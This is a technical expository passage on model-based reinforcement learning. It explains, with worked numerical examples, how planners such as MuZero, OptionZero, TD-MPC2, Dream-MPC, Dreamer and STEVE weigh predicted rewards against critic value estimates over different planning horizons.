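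Huang and colleagues measured these depths in 26 Atari games with a budget of 50 simulations. Ordinary MuZero's trees averaged 14.5 steps deep. The deepest tree in each game averaged 48.5 steps, so some searches spent almost the whole budget on a single sequence of actions. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained their model on sequences of only five steps, so a path this long extends well beyond the length used in training.

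### Longer steps with OptionZero

Huang and colleagues built OptionZero, an extension of MuZero that can search several actions in one step. For each state, a network predicts an option, which is the sequence of actions the agent is most likely to take next. The option includes as many actions as possible while their combined probability stays above one half. If the most likely action has a probability of 0.8 at every step, the option contains three actions, because three have a combined probability of 0.512 and four have 0.41. The agent learns these options from its own play.

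The learned model directly predicts the state at the end of the option and the total discounted reward along the way. In the worked example, an option from the present state to C would have a predicted reward of 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0 = 2.8. Adding the discounted leaf value, 0.729 × 6, gives 7.174, the same return as before, with one call to the model instead of three.

The search can still use single actions. It first selects an action in the usual way. If that action is also the first step of the option, the search compares the action and the option with a similar formula and follows the one with the higher score. If an option passes over a state that is already in the tree, OptionZero updates that state's records too. To find the return from A, it subtracts the reward that came before A and undoes one step of discounting, which gives (2.8 − 1) / 0.9 = 2. It then adds 0.81 × 6 to get 6.86, the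 same return as in the third simulation.

The table compares average results across the 26 games. A score of 100% matches a human tester.

| Longest option allowed | Average tree depth | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary MuZero) | 14.5 | 923% | 328% |
| 3 | 20.7 | 1,054% | 392% |
| 6 | 24.9 | 1,026% | 330% |

*OptionZero* improves on ordinary MuZero's mean score by 131.58 percentage points, a relative gain of about 14%. The abstract reports the percentage-point difference as "131.58%".

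Search depth cannot explain all of the differences in score. The version with the deepest trees scored lower than the version with options of up to three actions. In the game Hero, the average depth fell from 22.3 to 12.2 as the maximum option length rose from 1 to 6, yet the score rose from 13,568 to 19,919. In Bank Heist, the score fell from 1,098 to 907. Huang and colleagues suspect that the many possible options in that game made the model harder to learn. An option saves computation but requires the agent to predict further ahead correctly in a single step.

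### How TD-MPC2 plans

A robot's controls usually take continuous values, such as the force at each joint, so a planner can't list every possible action and build a tree from them. TD-MPC2 samples whole sequences of actions instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, places it among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, but lists robustness, reliable deployment and transfer between tasks as open problems.

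With the default settings that Hansen and colleagues give, each decision works as follows:

1. The agent encodes its observation as an internal state, z_0.
2. It samples 512 action sequences. The policy network produces 24 of them, and the other 488 come from a normal distribution with its own mean and spread for every step and every control.
3. It runs each sequence through the learned model and computes its score.
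4. It keeps the 64 sequences with the highest scores and refits the mean and spread of the distribution to them, giving more weight to better sequences.
5. It repeats the sampling, scoring and refitting until it has done six rounds, or eight if the robot has 20 or more controls.
6. It draws the first action from the final distribution and executes it. At the next decision it plans again, using the rest of the old plan as a starting point.

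The default horizon is 3, so the score of a sequence is

r̂_0 + γ r̂_1 + γ² r̂_2 + γ³ Q̂(z_3, a_3)

where Q̂ is the estimated action value at the end. All 512 sequences have the same horizon, so the planner never has to average a one-step return with a ten-step return. It also has no equivalent of MuZero's running mean. A sequence gets a score from its own predictions, and only the best sequences influence the next round.

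Refitting can temporarily produce poor plans. If passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right both score well, their average may lead straight into it. The next round samples and scores new sequences around that average, so the sequences that hit the obstacle should drop out and the distribution can settle on one side.

### How a three-step plan can pursue distant rewards

In the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robot tasks, TD-MPC2 makes 500 decisions per episode, but each plan covers only three. Later rewards enter the plan through Q̂, which discounts them by a factor γ per decision. Hansen and colleagues choose γ so that 1 / (1 − γ) equals one fifth of the number of decisions in an episode, within set limits. For these tasks γ is 0.99, so a reward 100 decisions away still counts for 37% of its value.

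Suppose a walking robot compares two plans. A lunge forward would earn a reward of 0.9 at each of the next three steps but leave the robot off balance, in a position with an action value of 60. A steadier stride would earn 0.5 per step and end in a position with an action value of 65.

| Plan | Three predicted rewards | Discounted final value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunge | 2.67 | 58.22 | 60.89 |
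| Steady stride | 1.49 | 63.07 | 64.55 |

The planner would choose the lunge if it counted only the rewards, but with the final value included it chooses the steady stride, giving up about 1.2 points of reward now for about 4.9 points of estimated reward later. The planner doesn't need to simulate the fall that might follow the lunge, as long as Q̂ is lower for positions from which the robot tends to fall.

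Planning with H = 3 avoids long simulations, but it can guide the robot towards a distant reward only if Q̂ has already learned about that reward. Each value target contains only one real reward, so information about a reward 100 steps away has to pass back through many estimates during training. Until this information reaches the estimates for states around the robot, no three-step sequence will score higher for leading towards the reward.

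### Changing the score in Dream-MPC

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) keeps TD-MPC2's networks and three-step horizon but replaces the sampling planner. It starts with only five action sequences from the policy network, blends them with actions from the previous plan, and then adjusts each sequence once by *gradient ascent*. This step calculates how a small change in each action would affect the score and shifts the actions in the direction that raises it. The agent executes the first action of the highest-scoring sequence.

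Dream-MPC needs 5 × 1 × 3 = 15 evaluations of the learned model per decision, compared with 512 × 6 × 3 = 9,216 for the sampling planner. The difference in time is much smaller, because a graphics processor can evaluate many sequences in parallel. In one simple task, a decision took 18.2 milliseconds with Dream-MPC and 18.8 with a sampling planner that used the same networks.

Dream-MPC also subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

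score = Σ (γ^h r̂_h − λ u_h) + γ^H Q̂(z_H, a_H) − λ u_H  (h = 0 to H − 1)

Here λ is 0.01. The agent has several value networks, and u_h is the mean of their estimates at step h times the standard deviation. The penalty is large where the networks disagree. Multiplying by the mean scales the penalty with the values in each task, so the same λ can be used for all tasks.

In the walking example, suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 throughout the lunge and 3 throughout the steady stride, and the mean estimates stay at 60 and 65. The lunge loses 0.01 × 60 × 0.5 = 0.3 at each of four points, or 1.2 in total. The steady stride loses 1.95 at each point, or 7.8 in total, which is more than its three rewards combined. The final scores are 59.69 for the lunge and 56.75 for the steady stride, so the planner now prefers the lunge.

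The penalty measures only how much the value networks disagree. A plan receives no penalty for errors in predicted rewards, or for a wrong predicted next state if the value networks agree about that state. The formula also assumes that values are positive. In a task with a reward of −1 per step, the mean would be negative, and subtracting u_h would raise a plan's score when the networks disagree.

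Spieler and Behnke tested the new planner on trained TD-MPC2 agents in 24 tasks. They also tested the agents acting directly on the policy network's output.

| Tasks | Policy network alone | Dream-MPC planner | TD-MPC2's own planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control Suite (mean score) | 367 | 433 | 657 |
| HumanoidBench (mean score) | 224 | 379 | 761 |
| Meta-World (success rate) | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

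The same trained networks performed much better with three steps of planning than without any. Dream-MPC improved on the policy network in all three groups but didn't match the sampling planner. With BMPC, a version of TD-MPC2 whose policy network learns to imitate the planner, its mean score was 20.5% higher than with BMPC's own sampling planner. Spieler and Behnke conclude that gradient ascent needs a good starting policy, partly because a better policy leads to better value estimates. Gradient ascent also relies on how the predictions change when an action changes slightly, and a network can get the value of a state nearly right while getting that slope wrong.

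The evidence for the uncertainty penalty is mixed. Hansen and colleagues had earlier tried it with the sampling planner, on a single agent that learned 80 tasks from a fixed dataset. A penalty strength of 0.01 raised the average score from 56.5 to 62.0, but a strength of 0.1 lowered it to 44.1. When Spieler and Behnke added the penalty to TD-MPC2's sampling planner in their own tasks, performance fell in all three task groups. With Dream-MPC and BMPC, removing the penalty slightly lowered the score in a humanoid running task, from 531 to 524, but raised the success rate in a button-pressing task from 0.67 to 1.00.

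The difference in training data may explain part of this. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't discover that it overvalues an action by trying it, so avoiding uncertain plans protects it. An agent that gathers its own data has already had the chance to correct many such errors, so the penalty may steer it away from good actions.

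## Averaging over several points of fallback to the critic

MuZero averages the returns from its simulations equally, so the mix of horizons depends on where the search goes. Dreamer also averages over horizons, but a single number, λ, fixes the weights in advance. Several later methods adjust the weights, or the horizon itself, according to how reliable the predictions seem at each point.

### The λ-return

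Dreamer imagines a trajectory of H steps and then works backwards from its last state. It starts with R_H = V̂(s_H) and computes every earlier return as

R_t = r̂_t + γ[(1 − λ) V̂(s_(t+1)) + λ R_(t+1)]

The bracket contains two estimates of the next state's value. The critic supplies V̂(s_(t+1)) directly, and R_(t+1) comes from the rest of the imagined trajectory.

With H = 2, the last step gives R_1 = r̂_1 + γ V̂(s_2). Substituting this into the formula for R_0 gives

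R_0 = r̂_0 + γ(1 − λ) V̂(s_1) + γλ r̂_1 + γ²λ V̂(s_2)

The first reward can be split into (1 − λ) r̂_0 and λ r̂_0. Grouping the terms then gives

R_0 = (1 − λ)[r̂_0 + γ V̂(s_1)] + λ[r̂_0 + γ r̂_1 + γ² V̂(s_2)]

The brackets hold the bootstrapped returns with horizons of 1 and 2. Repeating the substitution for longer trajectories, and writing R^(n) for the bootstrapped return with horizon n, gives

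R_0 = (1 − λ) Σ λ^(n−1) R^(n) + λ^(H−1) R^(H)  (n = 1 to H − 1)

The weights add up to 1. At λ = 0 only the one-step return counts, and at λ = 1 only the H-step return does.

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, list λ = 0.95 and H = 15 as the settings of the DreamerV3 agent they build on. With these settings, the one-step return has a weight of 0.05, the 14-step return about 0.026, and the full 15-step return 0.95^14, or about 0.49. The last weight is so large because it includes all the weight that an infinite trajectory would spread over returns of 15 or more steps.

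Dreamer's λ-return weights its estimates as if the agent stopped with probability 0.05 after each imagined step, always stopped at step 15, and used the critic's estimate wherever it stopped. On average, it would stop after 10.7 steps. Dreamer also computes λ-returns for the later states of the trajectory, which have fewer steps left. Averaged over all 15 starting points, the agent would stop after about 6.4 steps.

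In the MuZero example from the previous section, three simulations gave returns of 5.5, 4.42 and 7.174 for horizons of 1, 2 and 3, and their plain average was 5.70. Dreamer's λ-return with λ = 0.95 and H = 3 would weight them by 0.05, 0.0475 and 0.9025, giving about 6.96. This is close to the three-step return because the returns that fall back to the critic earlier get little weight.

### How the actor and critic learn from it

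In the first Dreamer, Hafner and colleagues train the critic to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the λ-return at every imagined state. They hold the λ-return fixed during this update, so the estimate moves towards it.

The actor learns to choose actions that raise the sum of the λ-returns along the trajectory. Dreamer trains the actor by gradient ascent through the model, the reward predictor and the critic, much as Dream-MPC adjusts a plan. Errors in the slopes of these predictions can therefore push the actor toward worse actions too. An actor trained without a critic was more sensitive to the choice of H.

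DreamerV3 keeps the same recursion and includes its continuation probability in the discount. In the DreamerV3 implementation described in *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta and Lee, 2026), the actor for continuous controls is still trained with gradients through the model, after the returns are divided by a measure of their scale. For discrete actions, the update compares the λ-return with the critic's estimate for the same state. If an action leads to a return of 12 where the critic had estimated 10, the actor becomes more likely to choose it. This update needs no gradients through the model, but it uses the critic twice, in the return and in the estimate the return is compared with.

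Gupta and Lee also note that the horizon setting in this code is the number of states, so a setting of 15 produces 14 imagined steps. The full return then has a weight of 0.95^13, or about 0.51.

Dreamer 4 still trains its critic on λ-returns. Its actor uses only the sign of the difference between the return and the critic's estimate, so a return 2 above the estimate counts the same as one 200 above it. This removes the need to rescale returns, but when the return and the estimate are nearly equal, a small error in either can reverse the update.

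### When falling back makes the target worse

With a fixed λ, the agent uses the same weights in a corridor it has crossed a thousand times and in a room it has never entered. Reducing λ in the unfamiliar room would limit the effect of model errors, but it would also give more weight to the critic, which may not have been trained on that room either.

Suppose an imagined state has a true value of 20. The rest of the trajectory gives an estimate of 18, and the critic gives 30. With λ = 0.95, the blend is 0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 18 = 18.6. Halving λ to 0.475 to rely less on the model raises the blend to 24.3 and the error from 1.4 to 4.3. If the trajectory's estimate were 5 and the critic's were 21, the same change would raise the blend from 5.8 to 13.4, much closer to the true value.

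A rule that measures only the model's reliability can't tell these cases apart. It would need to know the critic's error as well.

### Weighting horizons by disagreement

In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Ensemble Value Expansion*, Buckman, Hafner and colleagues (2018) include both predicted rewards and bootstrapped value estimates in their method, STEVE. They apply it to DDPG, a model-free agent with a policy network and an action-value network. STEVE changes only the targets for the action values, and the agent acts using the policy network alone.

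Each target starts with one real reward. STEVE then imagines up to H further steps and can fall back on the critic after any number of them, including zero, which gives H + 1 candidate targets. An earlier method, model-based value expansion, always used the target with the most imagined steps. It required tuning H for each task, with 10 steps for one simulated robot and 3 for another.

STEVE keeps four transition models, four reward predictors and four critics, each with its own random starting weights and its own samples of the data. For every horizon i, it computes the target with all 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations and takes their mean μ_i and variance σ_i². The final target is

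target = Σ w_i μ_i, where w_i = (1/σ_i²) / Σ_j (1/σ_j²)

The weights come from minimising the expected squared error of the average, which is its squared bias plus its variance. If the candidate targets are independent, the variance is Σ w_i² σ_i². For weights that add up to 1, this is smallest when each weight is proportional to 1/σ_i².

In the example above, suppose the four critics all give values near 30, so that the short target has a standard deviation of 1 and the long one has 4. The short target then gets 16 times the weight of the long one, and the blend is about 29.3. If the critics disagree and the short target's standard deviation rises to 8, the long target gets 4 times the weight of the short one, and the blend is 20.4. STEVE can therefore reduce the influence of inaccurate critics, provided the four critics make different errors.

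Buckman and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They left bias out because they could not find a reliable way to estimate it. All four critics learn by the same method from the same stored experience, so they can agree on a wrong value, which lowers the variance just as agreeing on the correct one would. The candidate targets also share rewards and networks, so they are not independent. Early tests suggested that accounting for this would improve performance slightly but take considerably more computation.

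Buckman and colleagues tested the weighting on a small chain of 101 states, where each step gives a reward of -1 and the last step gives 100. With a perfect model, both STEVE and the fixed-horizon method learned the values from a fifth of the samples that ordinary temporal-difference learning needed. When the model was changed to jump to a random state 10% of the time, the fixed-horizon method diverged, but STEVE still reached the correct values with half the samples that temporal-difference learning needed.

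They also tested STEVE on simulated robots. On the hardest tasks, including several with humanoid bodies, it was the only method they compared that learned much within 5 million frames. To test whether STEVE's weights were responsible, they kept the ensembles but used equal weights or λ-return weights (λ = 0.25 and 0.75) instead. These versions improved quickly at first, but plain DDPG later overtook them.

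This is fairly direct evidence that adaptive weights work better than fixed ones, though each version had only two runs and neither λ was close to Dreamer's 0.95. The humanoid result is also hard to interpret because STEVE stopped using the model almost immediately on that task, whereas on most tasks it gave about half the weight to targets with at least one imagined step. Its target was then essentially one real reward plus the average of four critics. The imagined returns may have helped early on, or some of the benefit may have come from averaging the critics.

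The critic also has to evaluate imagined states, which can differ from the stored states it learned from. Feinberg and colleagues, who developed model-based value expansion, found larger critic errors on imagined states, so they trained the critic on those states too. Dreamer does this by design. STEVE doesn't, but it gives less weight to a fallback point where the critics disagree. Buckman and colleagues briefly tried adding this training to STEVE, and the first results were not promising.

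### Looking further ahead when the critic is unreliable

*Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning* (Lu, Mordatch and Abbeel, 2019) studies a case in which only the critic can be wrong. The agent has an exact simulator of the current world, but the world can change without warning, and the agent never gets to restart after a mistake. It plans at decision time by sampling action sequences, as TD-MPC2 does, but chooses one horizon for each decision instead of averaging over several.

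Two tests set the horizon. If the standard deviation of an ensemble of critics exceeds a threshold, the agent uses the full horizon, H_full. Otherwise it checks the critics against its own plan:

ε(H) = (J_H − V̄(s_H))²

Here V̄(s_H) is the critics' average estimate for the state H steps ahead. J_H is the planned return from that state, the sum of the remaining H_full − H rewards and a final value estimate. The agent uses the longest horizon at which ε is still above a second threshold. In the example with estimates of 18 and 30, ε would be 144, so the planner would plan past that state unless the threshold was very high.

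The second test is needed because disagreement alone misses sudden changes. When the world changes, the critics may still agree on values that were right for the old world. Lu and colleagues report that ε is high in changing worlds while the standard deviation is not. STEVE's variance would miss the same changes. But as with the consistency test in the first section, a small ε doesn't prove that the critics are right, because J_H also ends in a critic estimate.

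To encourage exploration, the planner also combines the critics' estimates into a number between their average and their maximum, which raises a state's score when the critics disagree. Dream-MPC's penalty in the previous section lowers the score of such a state in tasks with positive values.

In one experiment, a simulated one-legged robot had to match a target speed that changed without notice. The main version of adaptive planning earned an average of 0.48 points per step. POLO, a similar planner that always uses the full horizon, earned 0.57, and a model-free agent called TD3 earned −2.42. When the target speed stayed the same, adaptive planning earned 0.12 and POLO 0.51. The variation between runs was large, but shortening the horizon didn't improve the robot's decisions.

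This is expected with an exact simulator, because looking further ahead introduces no model error. Shortening the horizon here is a way to save computation. Lu and colleagues gave the agent an exact model to set aside the problems of learning one, and their rule has no test for a bad model. With a learned model, a large ε could mean that the plan is wrong and the critic is right, but the rule would still lengthen the horizon.

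### Trust that shrinks along the trajectory

Wen and colleagues address the opposite problem with LucidWM, an agent that estimates how much experience supports each imagined step. DreamerV3's internal state includes 32 variables, each with 32 possible values, and the model predicts a probability for every value. The probabilities alone don't show how much data supports them, since a model could predict an outcome with 99% confidence after a thousand similar cases or after none.

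LucidWM therefore interprets the outputs of the transition network as amounts of evidence. If S is the total evidence for one variable, the *doubt* is

u = W / (W + S)

where W is 2 for the DreamerV3 version. If the agent had tried an action eight times in some state and the network had kept an exact count, S would be 8 and the doubt 0.2. An action that it had never tried there would have a doubt of 1. Standard DreamerV3 in effect assigns every transition a doubt of 0.01, equivalent to 198 observations.

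A neural network doesn't keep such counts, so Wen and colleagues add a training penalty that pushes the evidence towards zero. The prediction loss keeps the evidence high only where fitting real transitions requires it. They prove that this works when each state-action pair has its own entry in a table. For neural networks, where training on one pair also affects others, they rely on experiments.

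The agent averages the doubt over the variables and converts it into *trust*, τ = (1 − u) / (1 − 0.01), which is 1 when doubt is at its minimum. Trust then multiplies λ in the recursion:

R_t = r̂_t + γ[(1 − λτ_(t+1)) V̂(s_(t+1)) + λτ_(t+1) R_(t+1)]

If C_n is the product of the first n trust values, then for n below H the return with horizon n has weight λ^(n−1) C_(n−1) − λ^n C_n. One doubtful step therefore lowers the total weight of the returns that extend beyond it. In an example from the paper, the doubt in an eight-step trajectory is 0.4 at steps 3 and 4 and at its minimum elsewhere. The weight of the full return falls from 0.70 to 0.26, and most of the difference goes to the returns that fall back on the critic at steps 3 and 4.

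The doubt comes from the transition network alone, so it doesn't reveal errors in the reward predictor or in the critic's values for familiar states. Wen and colleagues analyse an imperfect critic in theory. If its largest error is Δ, lowering trust at a step tightens their bound on the error of the return only when the model's later one-step errors, measured in units of value, average more than (1 − γ)Δ. With γ = 0.997 and Δ = 10, that threshold is 0.03. But the agent estimates neither the model's error nor Δ when it sets the trust.

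They also prove that a critic trained only on these imagined returns eventually learns the policy's value inside the learned model, whatever the trust values are. Returns with different horizons then all have the same expected value, for the reason derived in the first section. At that point, falling back to the critic can't correct a model error, because the critic has learned the same error. Trust can still help while the critic is learning, or if the critic also learns from real rewards, as DreamerV3's does through its second loss.

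The experiments mostly test whether doubt rises when it should. In one, the agent learned a maze with one room sealed off, and Wen and colleagues then opened the door. They measured the probability that doubt would be higher for a frame from the new room than for a familiar frame, with 0.5 as chance. LucidWM scored 0.77, and applying the same formula to an unmodified DreamerV3 gave 0.24. Disagreement among three separately trained models scored only 0.21, because the walls looked familiar and all three confidently made the same predictions. This is another reason to be cautious about relying on ensembles, as STEVE does.

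Wen and colleagues also tested whether low trust indicates bad predictions. They imagined 15 steps from each of 480 real states per run and discarded the least trusted fifth of all imagined steps. On a running task learned from images, this removed 32% of the prediction error. But discarding the deepest steps instead worked about as well on the three tasks where they compared the two methods, and a fixed λ already gives deep steps less weight. Trust has a clear advantage only among steps at the same depth, where filtering by trust removed up to 23% of the error.

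The evidence that trust improves behaviour is weaker. In the survival game Crafter, LucidWM scored 15.6% against 9.0% for DreamerV3, but LucidWM also changes how the model learns and encodes observations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new return. The most prominent result is a single case in the maze, where Wen and colleagues repainted a dead end. An agent that turned round after three consecutive frames of high doubt reached its goal in 190 steps, while the same agent without this rule took 362. The rule uses doubt directly, without the critic or a return.

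For comparing plans at decision time, Wen and colleagues propose a different score:

score = Σ γ^k C_k r̂_k + γ^H C_H V̂(s_H)  (k = 0 to H − 1)

Here the weight taken from the predicted rewards goes to zero instead of to the critic, so a high value estimate can't make up for low trust in the model. In Crafter, choosing plans this way reduced deaths from 4.08 to 3.80 per thousand steps. The formula suits tasks with positive rewards. If every step has a reward of −1, a ten-step plan scores −10 without discounting or a final value. If trust drops to 0.5 after the first step, the score rises to −5.5, so lower trust makes the plan more attractive.

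### Gates based on how imagined states spread

Gupta and Lee use almost the same recursion with a different signal. They replace trust with a *gate*, a number g between 0 and 1:

G_t = r̂_(t+1) + γĉ_(t+1)[(1 − λg_(t+1)) V̂(s_(t+1)) + λg_(t+1) G_(t+1)]

Here ĉ is the predicted probability that the episode continues. A gate of 1 gives the ordinary λ-return, and a gate of 0 ends the sum of predicted rewards and uses the critic's estimate for the rest of the return. A low ĉ removes later reward from the total, while a low gate still counts that reward but relies on the critic's estimate of it.

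To set the gates, the agent trains two extra networks on internal states from its stored experience. One predicts the next change in state, and the other learns which direction leads towards more common states. Together they define a direction of movement at every point. The agent estimates the *divergence* of this movement, which is positive where neighbouring points spread apart and negative where they converge. It keeps a running total ℓ, starting at zero, and subtracts the divergence at each step, capping how much any one step can contribute.

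A *hard gate* is 1 while ℓ is at or above a threshold and 0 once ℓ falls below it. A *soft gate* is

g = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ℓ − threshold) / T))

where T controls how gradually it closes. At the threshold g is 0.5, so with λ = 0.95 the rest of the trajectory has a weight of 0.475. Soft gates multiply along the path, and three gates of 0.8 leave a factor of only 0.51. The same product reduces the influence of later imagined states on the training of the actor and critic. After a hard gate closes, those states have no influence at all.

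Gupta and Lee note that the imagined states come from DreamerV3's own model, while the divergence describes the movement predicted by the extra networks. A low total ℓ therefore doesn't establish that a prediction is wrong or even unusual, and they treat its usefulness as a hypothesis to test. Because ℓ starts at zero on every trajectory, it also can't show whether the first state was familiar.

The gates don't measure the critic's reliability either, though the paper's theory makes clear why it matters. If e(s) is the critic's average error at state s, the bias of the target is

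bias(G_t) = E[ γĉ(1 − λg) e(s_(t+1)) ] + E[ γĉλg × bias(G_(t+1)) ]

where ĉ and g both refer to step t + 1. Suppose the critic overvalues one state by 10, is accurate elsewhere, and γĉ is close to 1. An open gate at that state passes on 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 of the error, but a closed gate passes on all 10. The formula omits errors in the model and the reward predictor, so it describes the cost of an early fallback without the benefit of avoiding those errors. Gupta and Lee also prove that an early fallback reduces the variance of the target.

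Gupta and Lee compare ordinary DreamerV3 to agents with hard and soft gates on four simulated control tasks and the Atari game Pong, running each method ten times per task. Agents get 500,000 environment steps on the control tasks and 400,000 frames on Pong. There are also two baseline agents. One trains the extra networks but never uses the gates, and the other always stops at a fixed step. The second baseline is particularly important because gates could improve learning just by shortening the average horizon. Gupta and Lee report that the gated agents learned faster and performed better late in training than both baselines.

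Closing gates early also makes the updates smaller, because the agent divides its training loss by the full number of imagined states, including those with no weight. With hard gates, the agent also leaves out the discarded states when it calculates the scale of its returns, while with soft gates it includes them. Gupta and Lee warn that researchers have to control for these differences before crediting the signal. The gates save no computation in their implementation, because the agent imagines the whole trajectory before deciding how much of it to use.

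## How horizon length decides which predictor drives the choice

When a gate closes early, more of the return comes from the critic. In most current agents the critic supplies nearly all of the return anyway, because their horizons are short compared with the time over which they count rewards. But the critic doesn't necessarily determine which plan an agent chooses, because the choice depends on the difference between the plans' scores, and much of what the critic contributes can be the same for every plan.

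### How much of the score comes from each predictor

Suppose the agent receives the same reward r at every step forever and predicts rewards and values exactly. Every state then has a value of r / (1 − γ). The first H discounted rewards add up to r(1 − γ^H) / (1 − γ), and the discounted value after those H steps is γ^H r / (1 − γ). Dividing each by the total shows that predicted rewards supply a fraction 1 − γ^H of the score and the value estimate supplies γ^H.

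| H | Value share at γ = 0.9 | Value share at γ = 0.99 | Value share at γ = 0.997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 97.0% | 99.1% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 95.1% | 98.5% |
| 15 | 20.6% | 86.0% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 60.5% | 86.1% |
| First H with a share below half | 7 | 69 | 231 |

TD-MPC2 plans three steps ahead with γ = 0.99 in the DeepMind Control Suite, so its value estimate would supply 97% of the score. With MuZero's γ of 0.997, the value at the leaf would still supply 86% or 87% of the score on a path of about 48 steps, as long as the deepest paths Huang and colleagues measured.

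Dreamer computes the λ-return recursively, multiplying by γλ at each step, so the reward at step k has weight (γλ)^k in the first return. DreamerV3 sets γ = 0.997, λ = 0.95 and H = 15, and Hafner and colleagues use these values on all their benchmarks. *Mind Dreamer* (2026) lists the same values for its DreamerV3 baseline. With these values, γλ is 0.94715 and the fifteen reward weights add up to about 10.5. If all rewards are equal, the full discounted return is about 333 times a single reward, so the predicted rewards supply about 3.2% of the λ-return and the critic about 96.8%.

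Imagining further ahead would barely change this. With λ = 0.95, the weights sum to at most 1 / (1 − 0.94715), or about 18.9, however long the trajectory is. The critic would still supply 94.3% of the return, and only a larger λ or a smaller γ could reduce its share below that.

### Only the differences between plans matter

The size of a predictor's contribution to a plan's score is the wrong measure of its influence on the agent's choice. In a task that never ends, adding 1 to every reward would raise the score of every plan by 1 / (1 − γ), which is about 333 at γ = 0.997. Each predictor's share of the score would change, but the agent would make the same choices because every score would rise by the same amount.

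A better measure comes from subtracting the score of one plan from the score of another with the same horizon:

gap = Δrewards + γ^H ΔV

Δrewards is the difference between the two discounted sums of predicted rewards, and ΔV is the difference between the two value estimates at the end of the horizon. If the terms have opposite signs, the one with the larger absolute value determines the choice. If they have the same sign, the agent would make the same choice with either term alone.

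When the walking robot compared a lunge with a steady stride, the value estimate supplied more than 95% of both scores. Most of that was common to both plans and cancelled out, but the stride's lead on values outweighed its loss of 1.19 on rewards. If the final values had been 60 and 61 instead of 60 and 65, the stride would have gained only 0.97 on values, which is less than it lost on rewards, and the robot would have lunged. The predicted rewards would then have determined the choice, even though the value estimate still supplied more than 95% of each score.

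Adding one step to the planning horizon can shift the choice from depending entirely on one predictor to depending entirely on the other. Suppose a game pays 1 point per step, with γ = 0.997. Two plans differ only in that one collects a bonus point on the third step, after which both lead to the same state. The correct difference between their returns is 0.997², or about 0.994.

- At H = 2, the bonus lies beyond the horizon. The predicted rewards are equal, and the value estimate has to detect a difference of 1 point between two states worth about 333 each.
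- At H = 3, the reward predictor only has to predict the bonus. The plans end in the same state, so the value estimates cancel, even if they are badly wrong.

The value share falls only from 99.4% to 99.1% between these two horizons. Which predictor drives the choice depends on whether the horizon includes the rewards that distinguish the plans. In this game, a three-step horizon is enough. But if one plan leaves a robot off balance or uses up a scarce resource, the difference may affect rewards for hundreds of steps, and much of the gap between the plans stays in ΔV.

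### A wrong value at the fork

At the fork from the first section, the left path gives a reward of 1 immediately, and the right path gives rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 4 in sequence. The discount factor is 0.9. Suppose the agent predicts every reward correctly but estimates the value of the right path's third state as 1 instead of 3.6. Temporal-difference learning would pass this error back to the second state, giving it a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 instead of 3.24. The table shows the right path's score minus the left path's.

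| H | Difference in rewards | Discounted difference in values | Gap | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.81 | −0.19 | Left |
| 2 | −1 | 0.81 | −0.19 | Left |
| 3 | −1 | 2.916 | 1.916 | Right |
| 4 | 1.916 | 0 | 1.916 | Right |

At H = 2 the agent goes left because its value estimate for the third state is wrong. An estimate above about 1.23 would have made it go right, so it could undervalue that state by almost two-thirds and still choose correctly.

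The agent also goes right at H = 3, but only because it has a good value estimate for the fourth state. The predicted rewards still favour the left path. At H = 4 the agent goes right because the search reaches the reward of 4, and the value estimate does not affect the choice.

A longer horizon doesn't always help. Suppose the values are all correct but the agent predicts a final reward of 1 instead of 4. It now chooses correctly at H = 1, 2 and 3, where it relies on values. At H = 4 the right path scores only 0.729 × 1 = 0.729, and the agent goes left.

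### Sparse rewards

Many tasks give no reward until the agent achieves something, such as winning a game or leaving a maze. Suppose the only reward in a maze is 1 point at the exit, 20 steps away. Every plan shorter than 20 steps has a predicted reward of 0, so the choice depends entirely on the value estimate at H = 19, as it does at H = 1. With γ = 0.9, the formula for constant rewards would give the value estimate a share of only 13.5% at H = 19.

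The value estimate also has to be precise. With γ = 0.99, a state 10 steps from the exit is worth 0.914 and a state 11 steps away is worth 0.904. An error of about 1% can send the agent the wrong way.

Once a plan reaches the exit, the predicted reward replaces the value estimate for that plan. MuZero searches some branches deeper than others, so it may compare a branch that has reached a reward with one that still depends on a value estimate. If that estimate is too high, the search can favor its branch over one whose reward was predicted correctly.

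Some planners don't use predicted rewards. A joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts a compressed description of what comes next instead of the next image. Planners that use one usually look for actions that minimise the distance between the predicted state and a goal in this compressed space. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) notes that this distance can have many local minima, points that are better than everything nearby but are not the goal. A robot facing a wall with the goal just behind it may be stuck at a local minimum, because it has to move away from the goal to get round the wall. The paper trains the encoder so that distance corresponds to the negative of a value function, which reflects how long the agent would take to reach the goal.

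*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a planner whose critic estimates how far a state is from the goal, with lower numbers for states fewer steps away. The critic learns from stored data by temporal-difference learning. During planning, it evaluates only the last imagined state, and a second network repeatedly adjusts the actions to lower that estimate. The critic's estimate is the entire score at any horizon, even when the plan reaches the goal.

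Leaving out the rewards doesn't change which plan is chosen if every step costs the same, all plans are equally long and none reaches the goal before its last step, as with the pushing robot of Bejjani and colleagues. But if two plans both reach the goal early and stay there, their last states are equally good, so the critic gives them the same value even if one got there faster. Adding up the step costs would favor the faster plan.

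### When another step of search is worth it

People seem to combine planning with stored values too. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum* (Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues, 2016) reports evidence from a three-step task that people simulate a few steps and then rely on habitual values for the rest, a strategy called *plan-until-habit*. A habitual value is a stored average of past returns, so it can go out of date when the rewards change.

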